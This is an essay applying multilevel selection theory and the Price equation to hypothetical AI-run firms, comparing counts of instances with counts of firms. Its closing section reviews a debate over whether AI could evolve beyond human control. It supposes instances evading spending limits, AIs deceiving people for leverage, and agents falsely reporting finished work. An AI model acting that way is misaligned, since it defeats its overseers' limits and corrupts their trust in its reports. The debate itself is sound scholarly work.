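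*Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat, 2023) defines a group's fitness in multilevel selection 1 as the number of offspring members it produces, and in multilevel selection 2 as the number of offspring groups. For a bee colony, the first is the number of bees it raises and the second is the number of new colonies it founds. For an AI-run firm, they are the number of instances it contributes and the number of daughter firms it founds. Growth increases the number of instances but not the number of firms.

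A firm's instances can be counted without assuming that they reproduce. A firm can be credited with 900 new instances even if all of them came from a master template and none inherited its traits from an older instance. Selection among firms requires inheritance of the *firm's* traits, such as a policy of expanding under one budget.

### Ten large firms or forty small ones

Suppose there are ten firms of type A and ten of type B, each with 100 instances. Type A firms put everything into growth, and after a year each has 1,000 instances. Type B firms start daughter firms, and after a year each has 150 instances of its own and three daughter firms with 50 instances each, for a total of 300 instances in four firms.

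| | Type A | Type B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Instances at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Firms after a year | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Instances after a year | 10,000 | 3,000 | 77% |

Type A has a fitness of 10 and type B a fitness of 3 if we count instances. If we count firms, type A's fitness is 1 and type B's is 4. An observer will therefore report that the growing firms are taking over if they count instances, but that those firms are disappearing if they count firms.

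Both counts include whatever survives from the start of the year, which is why a type A firm scores 1 by firms although it has founded nothing. Counting only newly founded firms would give type A 0 and type B 3. (Whether growth can be a kind of fitness in its own right, without any offspring, is a separate question.)

Both counts are correct. A company that sells computing power to these firms would count instances, because type A now buys 77% of that power. A regulator who has to inspect every firm would count firms, because four in five inspections would be of type B. It would be a mistake to call type A fitter because it has more instances, and then conclude that most firms will soon be type A.

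### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω Δz)

The letter *z* stands for the trait, which here is 1 for type A and 0 for type B. The average, z̄, is therefore type A's share of the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over the year.

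Relative fitness, written ω (omega), is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average fitness. An individual with ω = 2 leaves twice as many successors as the average.

Cov(ω, *z*) is the selection term. It is the covariance of fitness with the trait, and it equals *S* in the breeders' formula.

E(ω Δ*z*) is the transmission term. Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its successors, and E means the average over all parents. If successors always match their parents, this term is zero.

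When the individuals are instances, average fitness is (10 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6.5. Relative fitness is then 10 ÷ 6.5 = 1.54 for type A and 3 ÷ 6.5 = 0.46 for type B. The covariance is the average of ω × *z* minus the average of ω times the average of *z*, which is 0.77 − 0.5 = 0.27. Type A's share rises by 27 percentage points, from 50% to 77%.

When the individuals are firms, average fitness is (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5, and relative fitness is 0.4 for type A and 1.6 for type B. The covariance is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so type A's share falls by 30 points, to 20%. The same equation, applied to the same year, gives selection for type A when the individuals are instances and against it when they are firms.

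The transmission term was zero in both calculations because every daughter of a type B firm was also type B. Suppose instead that one of each type B firm's three daughters adopts type A's policy and does not found new firms. A quarter of each type B firm's successors are then type A, so Δ*z* is 0.25 for type B, and the transmission term is (1.6 × 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The total change is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and type A ends with 40% of the firms. A direct count gives the same share, since 20 of the 50 firms are now type A.

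The same defections have little effect on type A's share of instances. The ten converted daughters have 500 instances in total, which raises that share from 77% to 81%. A large failure of inheritance among firms can therefore look small to someone who counts instances.

### Selection between firms, or just fast-growing instances?

In 1972 Price extended the equation to populations made up of groups by splitting the selection term into a between-group part and a within-group part, as in the earlier example of cells that make a helpful chemical. Here every instance in a firm is the same type, so the within-group part is zero. The whole change of 27 points therefore counts as selection *between firms* in favour of type A, although no type A firm has founded another.

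The firms may have had nothing to do with it. Michod discusses the same worry with an example from the biologist George Williams, who imagined deer that run at different speeds. If the deer fall into herds by chance, some herds will contain more fast deer and lose fewer to predators. In Williams's phrase, as Bourrat recounts it, a herd of fleet deer is also a fleet herd of deer. Price's equation will then find selection between herds, even if each deer would have done exactly as well alone.

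Michod and Deborah Shelton propose to separate such cases by asking how fit a member would be if it left its group. We could apply this test to the firms by imagining that an instance moves from a type A firm to a type B firm. If it kept launching new instances at type A's rate, the difference would lie in the instance. If it launched none because type B's lead agent would not allow it, the difference would lie in how the two firms are run.

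Current products make the second result more likely, since an instance without permission, money or credentials can do little. But this would have to be checked for each firm, and the equation can't be used to check it. Michod also warns that biologists need to do more work on this method, which assumes that only selection between groups can lower the fitness a member would have alone.

### Why the two counts disagree

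The number of instances always equals the number of firms multiplied by their average size. The same is true of growth:

growth in instances = growth in firms × growth in average size

For type A, this is 10 = 1 × 10. For type B, it is 3 = 4 × 0.75, because the average type B firm has shrunk from 100 instances to 75. The numbers of firms and instances grow at the same rate only when average firm size stays the same.

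If every firm split in two on reaching 200 instances, each daughter firm would start with 100, and the number of firms and the number of instances would both double with each full cycle. Bourrat gives a similar case for biological groups that produce offspring of their own size. If offspring groups are smaller than their parents by a predictable amount, the two measures differ, but each can still be converted into the other.

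Okasha thinks the connection can eventually disappear. In his account of how single cells became organisms, a group's fitness at first equals the output of its cells. Later it is only proportional to that output, and once the group has become an individual, the two are independent. In support, he points out that a person's fitness does not depend on how many cells they have.

That would make the disagreement over types A and B more than bookkeeping, because selection on instances and selection on firms could be separate processes working in opposite directions. Bourrat argues that this is impossible, at least in the long run.

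### Measuring over one year or three

Suppose type A firms stop growing at 1,000 instances, perhaps because one lead agent cannot coordinate more. Each type B lineage, meaning an original firm and all its descendants, keeps tripling its instances every year.

| Time | Instances per type A lineage | Instances per type B lineage | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| End of year one | 1,000 | 300 | 77% |
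| End of year two | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| End of year three | 1,000 | 2,700 | 27% |

By year three, type B is ahead on instances as well as on firms. Over one year, type A's instances multiply by 10 and type B's by 3. Over three years, type A's instances multiply by an average of about 2.2 a year, while type B's still multiply by 3. The two ways of counting gave different results over one year only because that period was too short to include type A's limit.

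Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, makes a related argument about the evolution of sex. Other things being equal, asexual organisms multiply twice as fast as sexual ones, because asexual females produce only daughters, while sexual females also produce sons, which do not bear young. But sexual species adapt faster when their environment changes. Okasha took this as a case where selection among organisms favours asexual reproduction and selection among species favours sexual reproduction.

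Bourrat replies that Okasha has compared organisms over one generation with species over perhaps millions of years. Asexual organisms and asexual species both do better over a single generation, but sexual organisms and sexual species both do better over millions of years, as environments change. There may be one process that changes direction over time, rather than two processes in conflict.

A biologist's blog post, *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2*, describes the view Bourrat opposes, that if selection drives individuals one way and species the other, individual selection and species selection must be different processes. Okasha has held to that view. When the philosopher Ken Waters pressed him on whether the two kinds of selection were only two descriptions of one process, he answered, "I insist that the difference is factual".

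Unequal time spans cannot explain the original disagreement about types A and B, because both counts covered the same year. To explain it, Bourrat must also assume that groups have a maximum size. If they do, a kind of member cannot keep multiplying forever inside its existing groups and eventually needs more of them. This also answers the point about body weight, because a person's cells can have a great many descendant cells in the distant future only if the person has a great many human descendants.

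The number of firms can't grow faster than the number of instances indefinitely either. If type B lineages quadrupled their firms every year but only tripled their instances, their average firm would shrink by a quarter each year. After 17 years it would have less than one instance, which is impossible. Over a long enough period, neither type can sustain different growth rates for firms and instances.

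Bourrat accepts that the argument fails if groups can grow without limit, and gives an example. One type of group always leaves two offspring groups, each three times its own size, and another always leaves three, each twice its own size. Both types multiply their members sixfold in a generation. After five generations, the membership of each has grown 7,776-fold, but the first type has 32 groups and the second has 243. The two measures will not converge, however many generations pass. Bourrat thinks that species might behave like this, because nothing fixes how many members a species can have, but that organisms do not.

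AI-run firms fall somewhere between organisms and species. Gravity and water supply limit the height of an oak, but nothing about an instance sets a similar limit on the size of a firm. Chips, customers and the difficulty of coordination would still soon limit a fast-growing firm. A firm that started with 100 instances and grew tenfold every year would need 100 million after six years. Bourrat's argument therefore probably applies to firms like type A. A firm that grew by 5% a year could go for decades without reaching any limit, and the two counts could disagree throughout.

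Measuring over a longer period can mislead, however. Suppose there are only enough clients for 13,000 instances, and clients rarely change their bookkeeper. At the end of year one the market is full, with 77% of the instances in type A firms. Type B cannot triple again, so the three-year figures no longer apply. Bourrat makes a similar point about the evolution of organisms from single cells. A cell that specialises in reproduction does well inside a body but would lose to its rivals in a world of single cells, so its success late in the process doesn't show which cells would have won at the start. Type A's early lead would matter most in markets where a firm's growth keeps rivals out.

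### Spreading the risk of failure

So far no firm has failed. Suppose now that each firm has a 10% chance of failing during the following year and that the failures are independent, meaning that one firm's failure doesn't change another's chance of failing. A type A lineage has only one firm, so it has a one in ten chance of ending. A type B lineage ends only if all four of its firms fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

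New small firms may be more fragile than one large firm, but the advantage remains even if they are much more likely to fail. If each type B firm had a 50% chance of failing, all four would fail one time in 16, which is still less often than one in ten.

Plants that spread by runners get the same protection. Clarke notes that a genet dies only if all its ramets die at once. *Next-Gen Plant Clonal Ecology* (Franklin, Alpert and colleagues) lists "reproductive insurance" among the consequences of splitting into independent units.

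This benefit doesn't appear in the average of either measure of fitness. With a 10% failure rate, both types of lineage lose a tenth of their instances on average, leaving type A with 900 of its 1,000 and type B with 270 of its 300. But a type A lineage loses either everything or nothing, while a type B lineage usually loses a little or nothing.

The figure of one in 10,000 is correct only if the four firms fail independently, and firms that run on the same model do not. The provider might withdraw the model or double its price. A flaw in the weights might lead all four firms to file the same faulty tax return in the same week.

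A small shared risk removes most of the protection. Suppose each firm's chance of failing is still 10%, but two percentage points of that come from a fault in the model that would ruin all four firms together. The chance of losing the whole lineage is then just over 2%, about 200 times what it was before. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared fault, because the chance that the four firms fail separately in the same year is less than one in 20,000. Founding a fifth or a tenth daughter would therefore barely reduce the risk, but moving one of the four to another provider's model could reduce it a lot.

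The daughters also share any mistakes in the template, unless each can correct its own instructions and memory.

A shared model exposes type A firms to common risks as well. If all ten rent the same model, a fault in it that ruins one will ruin the rest, even though they are separate firms. So four firms under one parent may be no safer than four unrelated firms, and four firms that share a model may be less safe than two that use different models.

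### How botanists choose between ramets and genets

Botanists who study plant populations have to make this choice before they can count anything. Clarke observes that their reasons for counting vary. Some want to compare how well different ways of life do in different places, some want to know whether a rare species is spreading, and some want to measure selection, but all of them need a record of births and deaths.

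Many botanists use a table of rates, called a population matrix. It sorts plants into classes, often by size, and gives the chance that a plant in one class will survive, move to another class or produce new plants. Botanists can record clonal spread in the table as either growth or reproduction. Suppose a strawberry plant with one cluster of leaves puts out three runners, and all three take root. If a botanist treats this as growth, the table shows one plant that has moved into a larger size class, and the population stays the same size. Treating it as reproduction adds three new plants, so the population quadruples. The firm counts for types A and B differ in the same way.

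Janovský, Herben and Klimešová (2017), in *Accounting for clonality in comparative plant demography*, reviewed how botanists had treated clonal spread in studies of clonal plants from central Europe. Most tended to treat it as growth in size. Janovský and his colleagues call it primarily a growth process, but say that in many cases it produces new individuals from a demographer's point of view.

They also found that researchers avoid clonal plants that spread far sideways. The choice matters most for these plants, because their ramets end up far apart and are hard to trace to one another. Treating clonal spread as growth may therefore work well in published studies partly because botanists have left out the hardest cases. That success is weak support for treating an AI-run firm's distant, self-governing branches as growth.

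A botanist who counts genets still has to track their ramets, because a genet with more ramets can usually make more seeds and is less likely to die out. Clonal spread therefore affects a genet's fitness even if no new ramet counts as offspring. If the botanist counts ramets instead, both seeds and runners produce offspring. A ramet from a runner carries almost all its parent's genes, whereas a seedling from a cross carries about half, so a simple total treats two different contributions as equal.

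### New firms and new branches in US statistics

Economists routinely separate new firms from the growth of existing ones. US statisticians distinguish a firm from an establishment, which is a single place of business, such as a shop, office or factory. A chain with 200 restaurants is one firm with 200 establishments. When it opens another restaurant, statisticians record the birth of an establishment but not of a firm.

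The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) treats business formations as firm births. The Census Bureau (2026) projected that applications filed in July 2026 would lead to 29,959 new businesses with employees within a year. That figure excludes new branches of existing chains.

Spin-offs need a further rule. In the bureau's records on the age of businesses, a newly identified firm takes the age of its oldest establishment. If a company's northern office became a separate business a year after opening, the records would list the new firm as one year old. This is sensible for human firms, though it records when the office opened, not when it became independent.

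Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2022) show how much the distinction matters in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*. For each firm, they multiplied the number of establishments by the average number of workers in each. This is the same calculation as multiplying the number of firms by their average size, but applied within a firm. Between 1990 and 2014, the average US firm grew from about 23 workers to over 25. The average number of establishments per firm rose from 1.2 to over 1.5, while the number of workers per establishment stayed level or fell slightly. American firms had grown by opening branches, and very large firms and service businesses accounted for most of this growth.

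Counting only firms would have shown fewer, larger individuals, while counting establishments would have shown a population multiplying at roughly constant body size. Using a model of the economy, Cao and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to three causes that a count of new firms alone would not show: cheaper expansion into new products or places, fewer closures of establishments, and slower overall productivity growth.

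Official counts differ even when definitions are clear. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) report in *New U.S. Business Establishments* that by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million more private establishments with employees than the Census Bureau did. Part of the gap comes from employers that provide services to elderly and disabled people, many of which only the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes. Another part comes from firms that appear in both sets of records but have many more establishments in one than the other.

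That second cause weakens the earlier finding somewhat, because the rise from 1.2 to over 1.5 establishments per firm comes from the records with the higher counts. The 2022 study found a similar but smaller trend in Census data. It is therefore fairly certain that the number of establishments per firm rose, but unclear by how much.

Defining a firm is also difficult. Cao and colleagues identified each firm by its employer identification number, a tax ID. A company may change its number after a merger or for accounting reasons while its shops carry on as before. A count of new numbers would then include the existing company as a new firm.

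AI-run firms would fit these statistics badly. The July projection covers only businesses that will owe payroll tax, so it would omit a daughter firm with no employees. Andon Labs formally employs the two people Luna hired, so their shop in San Francisco would probably count as an establishment of Andon Labs rather than as a firm. A bookkeeping branch of 60 instances might have no place of business.

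Firm size is a problem too, because these records measure it in workers. A type A firm that went from 100 instances to 1,000 without hiring anyone would appear not to have grown, and a type B firm's three daughters would be missing from the records. The model provider's billing records would show the extra instances in both cases, but if all four type B firms paid through one account, the provider would see a single customer that had tripled in size.

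## Can growth or survival count as fitness without offspring?

If we count only the number of firms, the type A firms did no better than firms that did nothing all year, although each had grown tenfold. Some philosophers think such a count is incomplete, because a living thing can succeed in evolution by growing or just by surviving. Some economists treat a firm's growth as its fitness.

### Bouchard on aspens that last instead of reproducing

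The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008) that fitness can be assessed by how long lineages persist compared with others. He reached this view by thinking about clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems. He holds that having offspring is one way for a lineage to last, but that a single individual that stays alive can also be a lineage.

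As Papale (2020) explains in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, Bouchard treats an aspen's suckers as growth that lets it survive for thousands of years and take ground from other species. Someone who counted only its seedlings might conclude that it had failed.

Persistence and growth can rank firms differently, though. A firm might borrow heavily, expand to 10,000 instances and collapse after five years, while a rival with 100 instances lasts for fifty. The rival is fitter by Bouchard's measure, under which growth matters only if it helps a lineage last.

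Bouchard also argues that a single aspen can evolve internally, because its trunks vary and some spread while others wither. Papale accepts this but denies that it is evolution without reproduction. Bouchard reserves "reproduction" for making genetically new individuals, whereas Papale says that the trunks, or their cells, are reproducing. A firm that forks its careful instances more often than its hasty ones would be similar, because the instances have offspring even if the firm has none. A clearer test of Bouchard's idea that evolution can happen without reproduction would need things whose parts don't reproduce either.

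### Selection among grains of sand

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, takes such a case from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. As granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, but its quartz grains survive and wash down to the shore. The remaining grains are on average tougher than the original mixture, although no grain has had offspring. Bourrat calls things that can only last or perish "survivors", and counts this sorting as a weak form of natural selection.

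He simulated it with 5,000 individuals, each with a fixed chance of surviving a round, chosen at random between 0 and 99%. If the chances are spread evenly, about 410 individuals should remain after ten rounds and 18 after a hundred. The survivors' average chance of getting through the next round rises from about 50% at the start to 91% after ten rounds and 98% after a hundred. No individual has become tougher, but selection has changed the population and nearly emptied it, as it did with the caterpillars.

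Papale objects that such a population will probably die out before any individual collects a series of improvements. Bourrat agrees that an individual is very unlikely to collect such a series, though he thinks it could happen with enough luck or an enormous population.

Bourrat also tried adding an individual that could have offspring. If the offspring could not reproduce, the population still died out, only later. When the ability to reproduce could be inherited and improved by mutation, reproducing individuals made up over 99.5% of the population after 104,000 rounds. This suggests that a firm's line can still die out after it founds a hundred daughter firms if none of them has the money or permission to found others.

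### Clades and the chemostat

A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, such as the mammals. Its species can split into new species, but the new species belong to the same clade, so most biologists say clades grow or die out but don't reproduce. Yet some clades last much longer than others, and the reason isn't always luck. For example, a clade whose species live in many places and eat many different things is hard to wipe out.

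Defenders of selection among clades compare clades to bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh nutrients at the same rate as liquid drains out. In their idealised one-litre vessel, the draining keeps the number of bacteria at about a billion. On average, half the cells wash away after each round of division.

We can treat each cell alive at a given moment, with all its future descendants, as a "subclone". At first there are a billion subclones, each with one cell. As cells wash away, subclones disappear, until every cell in the vessel descends from one of the original billion. If one cell has a mutation that makes it divide faster, its subclone is more likely to be the one that remains.

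This is ordinary selection through reproduction if we count cells, but selection without reproduction if we count subclones, because the number of subclones falls from a billion to one and the surviving subclone has only grown. The model's defenders accept that both descriptions concern the same events, but they think the second is still useful because a subclone could last for many different reasons. Its cells might divide faster, stick to the wall where they don't wash out, or supply one another with nutrients. Someone who knows that a subclone has one of these advantages can explain why it was likely to last without knowing which mutation was responsible.

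A market with a fixed number of clients is like such a vessel. If one bookkeeping firm keeps growing, its rivals may close one by one until it serves every client. That is an evolutionary change in the market, and it would be hard to describe if fitness required offspring.

The firm's growth or survival might still be a by-product of something that happened to its parts, as with the herd of fast deer. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) describes a similar case, in which grey squirrels drive red squirrels extinct because each grey squirrel is better at finding food. But Hermida and Okasha count the advantage as the species' own if sexual species outlast asexual ones because they adapt faster. Fast-dividing bacteria look more like the squirrels, while a firm that survives because its offices serve many different industries looks more like the sexual species.

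### Dennett and Godfrey-Smith on persistence

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith discusses the Nuer and the Dinka, two neighbouring peoples of East Africa, as a possible case of selection between groups. In this case, a tribe grows rather than founding daughter tribes. He grants that persistence can lead to novelty, because a group that persists has the chance to turn into a new kind of group, but he calls this a "weaker link" than the one reproduction provides.

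Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no grounds for calling it weaker. He thinks there is a continuum between lasting or growing better than others and reproducing more than others, and that this continuum deserves as much attention as bottlenecks or integration. His main example is the chemistry that preceded life. Before anything could copy itself reliably, some cycles of chemical reactions and primitive membranes lasted longer or grew faster than others. Dennett suggests that they were stable enough for new features to develop in them, which made the first true reproducers more likely to appear. He compares them to the undergraduate student body at Tufts, his university, which keeps some characteristics from year to year as students come and go.

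The example supports the modest conclusion that persistence must be able to contribute something to the origin of new features, since life presumably began with things that could not yet reproduce. But Dennett himself says that this process paved the way for reproduction, which then took over. That fits Godfrey-Smith's description of a weaker link quite well.

Godfrey-Smith's published reply to Dennett deals with other matters, but in answering Kim Sterelny he wrote that it is a mistake to see things that don't reproduce as units of selection. Sterelny had raised the case of acacia trees that grow hollow structures for ants, which guard the trees in return. A tree with its ants looks like a single well-adapted unit but, like a squid with its glowing bacteria, doesn't reproduce as one. Godfrey-Smith answered that the trees and the ants each evolved with the other as part of their surroundings.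 These two histories explain why the pair works so well, without any selection among pairs.

The same caution applies to firms. A bookkeeping firm might combine one company's model, improved over years, with another company's accounting software. If the two work well together, the firm will look well adapted from its first day, even if no other bookkeeping firm has ever existed.

Much of this disagreement is about what to call natural selection. Hermida and Okasha accept selection by survival alone as natural selection, provided it acts on a population whose members vary. Godfrey-Smith has called such selection "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". All three agree that it can make a feature more common. The more important dispute is whether it can build new features, a task for which reproduction has an advantage that can be calculated.

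### What reproduction adds: more places for the next improvement

*Evolution and Natural Selection*, another of Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapters, explains the advantage using the eye. In its example, some animals have every gene needed for an eye except one. The last mutation is useful only if it happens in one of these animals. If they are rare, it will probably happen in another animal instead. If they have many offspring, there are many more "independent experiments" in which it could complete the eye. Selection therefore makes the eye much more likely to evolve, although it does not produce the mutation.

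Suppose a bookkeeping firm has found a good way to divide work among its instances, and one further change would greatly improve it. The change is useless to firms that organise their work differently. Each firm has a 1% chance of making the change in any year. If the successful firm remains the only one of its kind, the improvement has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year. If it has founded enough daughters to make 50 such firms, the chance that at least one of them makes the change is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. That firm can then found daughters that start with both improvements.

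The number of such firms matters here, not just their market share. If 49 of the 50 closed, along with every other kind of firm, the last one would have the whole market but only a 1% chance again.

Having daughter firms also spreads the risk of failure, so one of the 50 firms can try a reorganisation that might bankrupt it without endangering what the others have learned.

Growth can provide many trials too, when part of the firm can make the improvement on its own. A thousand instances might each try a different wording for client reminders, and a shared memory could give the best one to all of them. But a firm can't easily try a thousand versions of its whole budget or chain of command at once. The more an improvement depends on how the entire firm is organised, the greater the advantage of having several firms. A single firm can narrow the gap by letting its departments try different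 arrangements, though this independence also makes them more like daughter firms.

### The economists' equation: growth as fitness

Evolutionary economists often describe competition without mentioning offspring at all. Their standard equation says that a firm gains market share in proportion to its advantage over the average:

ds/dt = a × s × (f − f̄)

- *s* is the firm's share of the market, from 0 to 1.
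- ds/dt is the rate at which that share changes.
- *f* is the firm's fitness, for which economists may use its productivity, meaning how much it produces for a given cost.
- f̄ is the average fitness of all the firms in the market, with each firm weighted by its share.
- *a* is a positive number that describes how strongly the market rewards an advantage.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has 20% of the market and is 30% more productive than the average, so *f* is 1.3 and f̄ is 1. If *a* is 0.5 per year, its share initially rises at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three percentage points a year. If *a* is 0.05, its share initially rises at 0.3 points a year. As the firm grows, it makes up more of the average, so its lead over the average shrinks, and its share stops rising when it has the whole market.

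The equation has the same form as the replicator dynamics, a basic model in biology. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*'s version, a type's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its average number of offspring, divided by the average for the whole population. The calculation still works if a firm's growth replaces offspring. If a firm with 20% of the market increases its sales by 50% in a year while its rivals' sales rise by 10%, total sales rise by 18%, and the firm's new share is 20% × 1.5 ÷ 1.18, or about 25%. At those rates, it will have more than half the market within five years without founding any other firms.

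The Price equation also allows this substitution. According to the chapter, the equation's link between "ancestors" and "descendants" is usually reproduction but can also be persistence. A firm this year can therefore count as the descendant of the same firm last year.

But the mathematics does not show that growing and having offspring are the same process. If *f* is a firm's growth rate, the equation is true by arithmetic, because firms that grow faster than average gain market share whatever caused their growth. If *f* is productivity, the equation is an empirical claim that could be false, because productive firms may not be the ones that grow.

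AI-run businesses already give some reason for doubt. Polsia grew while losing money on many of its customers, and Mona's café has stayed open without making a profit. We can't infer much about mature markets from either case, but they show that investors and sponsors can keep a firm growing or alive for reasons other than productivity. If clients rarely change their bookkeeper, *a* would also be small.

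A fair test would measure each firm's productivity first and its growth afterwards. If a researcher measured both over the same year, any link between them might exist because growth raised productivity, since a firm with more clients can spread the cost of its software among them.

### One firm that grows and rewrites itself

An AI-run bookkeeping firm might outgrow and outlast its rivals while improving its own instructions every week. Over the same period, everyone's accounts might become far more accurate. To find out how much selection among firms contributed, one can separate its effect from that of the changes firms made to themselves.

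Suppose two firms each have half the market. One gets 90% of its clients' tax returns right and the other 70%, so the average across all clients is 80%. A year later, the better firm has 60% of the market and gets 95% right, while the other still gets 70% right. The average is now 85%. If neither firm's accuracy had changed, clients moving to the better firm would have raised the average to 82%. So two of the five points come from the shift in market share, which may count as selection between the firms, and three come from one firm's improvement.

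If the weaker firm then closes, the remaining one has 100% of the market. Its share can't rise any further, so while it has no rivals, any improvement must come from changes within the firm rather than selection among firms.

Hermida and Okasha illustrate the underlying distinction with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. The children in a school class are all good at music. This could be because each child had years of training, or because the school admits only children who pass a difficult music exam. The exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, but not how any of them became good at music. Natural selection, like the exam, can explain why the market now has accurate bookkeepers, but a firm's own history has to explain how that firm became accurate.

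Hermida and Okasha use this distinction to criticise recent versions of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life as a whole keeps the Earth habitable. Some of its defenders say that life on Earth has undergone selection by surviving one crisis after another. They reply that this describes change in a single thing rather than in a population, and that nobody can tell selection from luck in such a case. A coin biased towards heads that lands heads on its only toss might have done so without the bias.

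A firm can improve itself in several ways. *Evolution and Natural Selection* distinguishes successful variants that spread by reproducing from those that some central mechanism keeps. In trial-and-error learning, the brain registers which actions worked and repeats them; the actions don't reproduce themselves. A lead agent does something similar when it tests three wordings of a reminder and writes the best one into the firm's instructions. The chapter also notes that brains can reason and plan without trying out every idea. If the lead agent reads a new tax law and corrects the refund rule before anyone files a return, there may have been no competing variants.

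Each source of improvement would leave different evidence:

- **Selection among firms** would appear as clients moving from less accurate firms to more accurate ones, or as inaccurate firms closing, while individual firms stayed much the same. Researchers would also need to show that accuracy caused the shift, because the accurate firms might simply have been cheaper.
- **Trial and error within a firm** would leave records of several versions, their results and a decision to keep one.
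- **Design** would leave a record of someone, or an agent, working out a change before the firm had results from using it. The improvements in Project Vend were largely of this kind, since people gave Claudius better tools and newer models.
- **Selection among instances** would require family trees in which instances with a useful habit were forked more often and their forks kept the habit.

A firm's records may be incomplete, and an agent's account of why it made a change may be wrong. But researchers can restart an AI-run firm if someone saved its old template, which they can't do with the Earth. They could run 50 copies with the old refund rule and 50 with the new one in a simulated market, and compare how many of each went bankrupt. This could show that the new rule makes survival more likely, although the original firm might still have survived without it.

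## What the answer changes in the debate over evolving AI

What counts as reproduction also matters in a dispute about AI safety. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems may soon evolve by natural selection and become hard to control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that people still breed AI, much as they breed dogs. Both sides think the danger depends on who controls reproduction.

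### Breeders and ecosystems

The warning distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem, a simulation called Tierra in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody selects the programs for any trait.

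*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calls for "absolute and complete" human control over the reproduction of AI systems, because imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Breeding AI is also riskier than breeding animals, because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive people, whereas farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals.

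The comparison with antibiotics works only if the things being controlled have offspring that resemble them. Resistance spreads because surviving bacteria have resistant descendants. If a bookkeeping firm starts every instance from the same template, an instance that finds a way around its spending limit doesn't pass the method on unless it records it where other instances can read it. A firm that only grows might still learn to evade a limit by planning or by trial and error, so weak control would still be a problem, but not because of natural selection.

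### Boudry and Friederich on degrees of Darwinian evolution

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competing AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions, and that selection will therefore make them selfish and hungry for power. In an earlier paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply that the conditions are only a minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places populations along several scales, such as how faithfully individuals are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. A population can meet all three conditions and still be a marginal case.

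For AI, they think the most important scale is how far intelligent agents direct the process. An engineer can predict what a change will do and can replace a whole design at once, whereas mutations are mostly small and blind. Developers also borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge.

Two of their marginal cases resemble ways an AI-run firm can expand. One is growth without clear reproduction, as in empires, which is like a firm adding instances under a single budget. The other is copying without a source of variation, as in most computer viruses, which is close to launching instances from a fixed template. Neither looks much like the evolution that Hendrycks fears. Daughter firms come closer because they have a clear beginning and can inherit changes to a template, though someone may have designed those changes.

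### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry calls AI "domesticated" while humans control its reproduction and "feral" if it reproduces without human supervision. The disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

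No person approves each new agent in that system, so for Boudry, controlling reproduction must mean setting the standard for success rather than authorising every copy. A brewer controls yeast in this way, choosing which batch to keep without supervising each cell division.

The *PNAS* paper objects that control is often scattered. Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all favour different traits. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, since medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central programme. His answer is good where people do the choosing, but weaker for a firm whose lead agent decides which instances to fork, because the breeder is then an AI.

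*PNAS* published Boudry's shorter version of these arguments with a response. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a firm whose 1,000 instances each do 100 tasks a day will encounter it about once a day, whether the added copies count as growth or reproduction.

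In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but points out that dog breeders also judged animals by their looks and behaviour for millennia, without knowing any genetics. The comparison is somewhat reassuring about breeding for the wrong trait, but less so about rare faults in something that can make a thousand copies of itself in an afternoon.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think an AI that deceives people could gain leverage over them, and eventually the ability to copy itself with inherited differences. Boudry replies that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because successful deception doesn't affect how widely it spreads. This is true of an instance launched from a template, but if a lead agent forks whichever instances report the fastest work, false reports of finished work could spread just as hasty guessing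 could.

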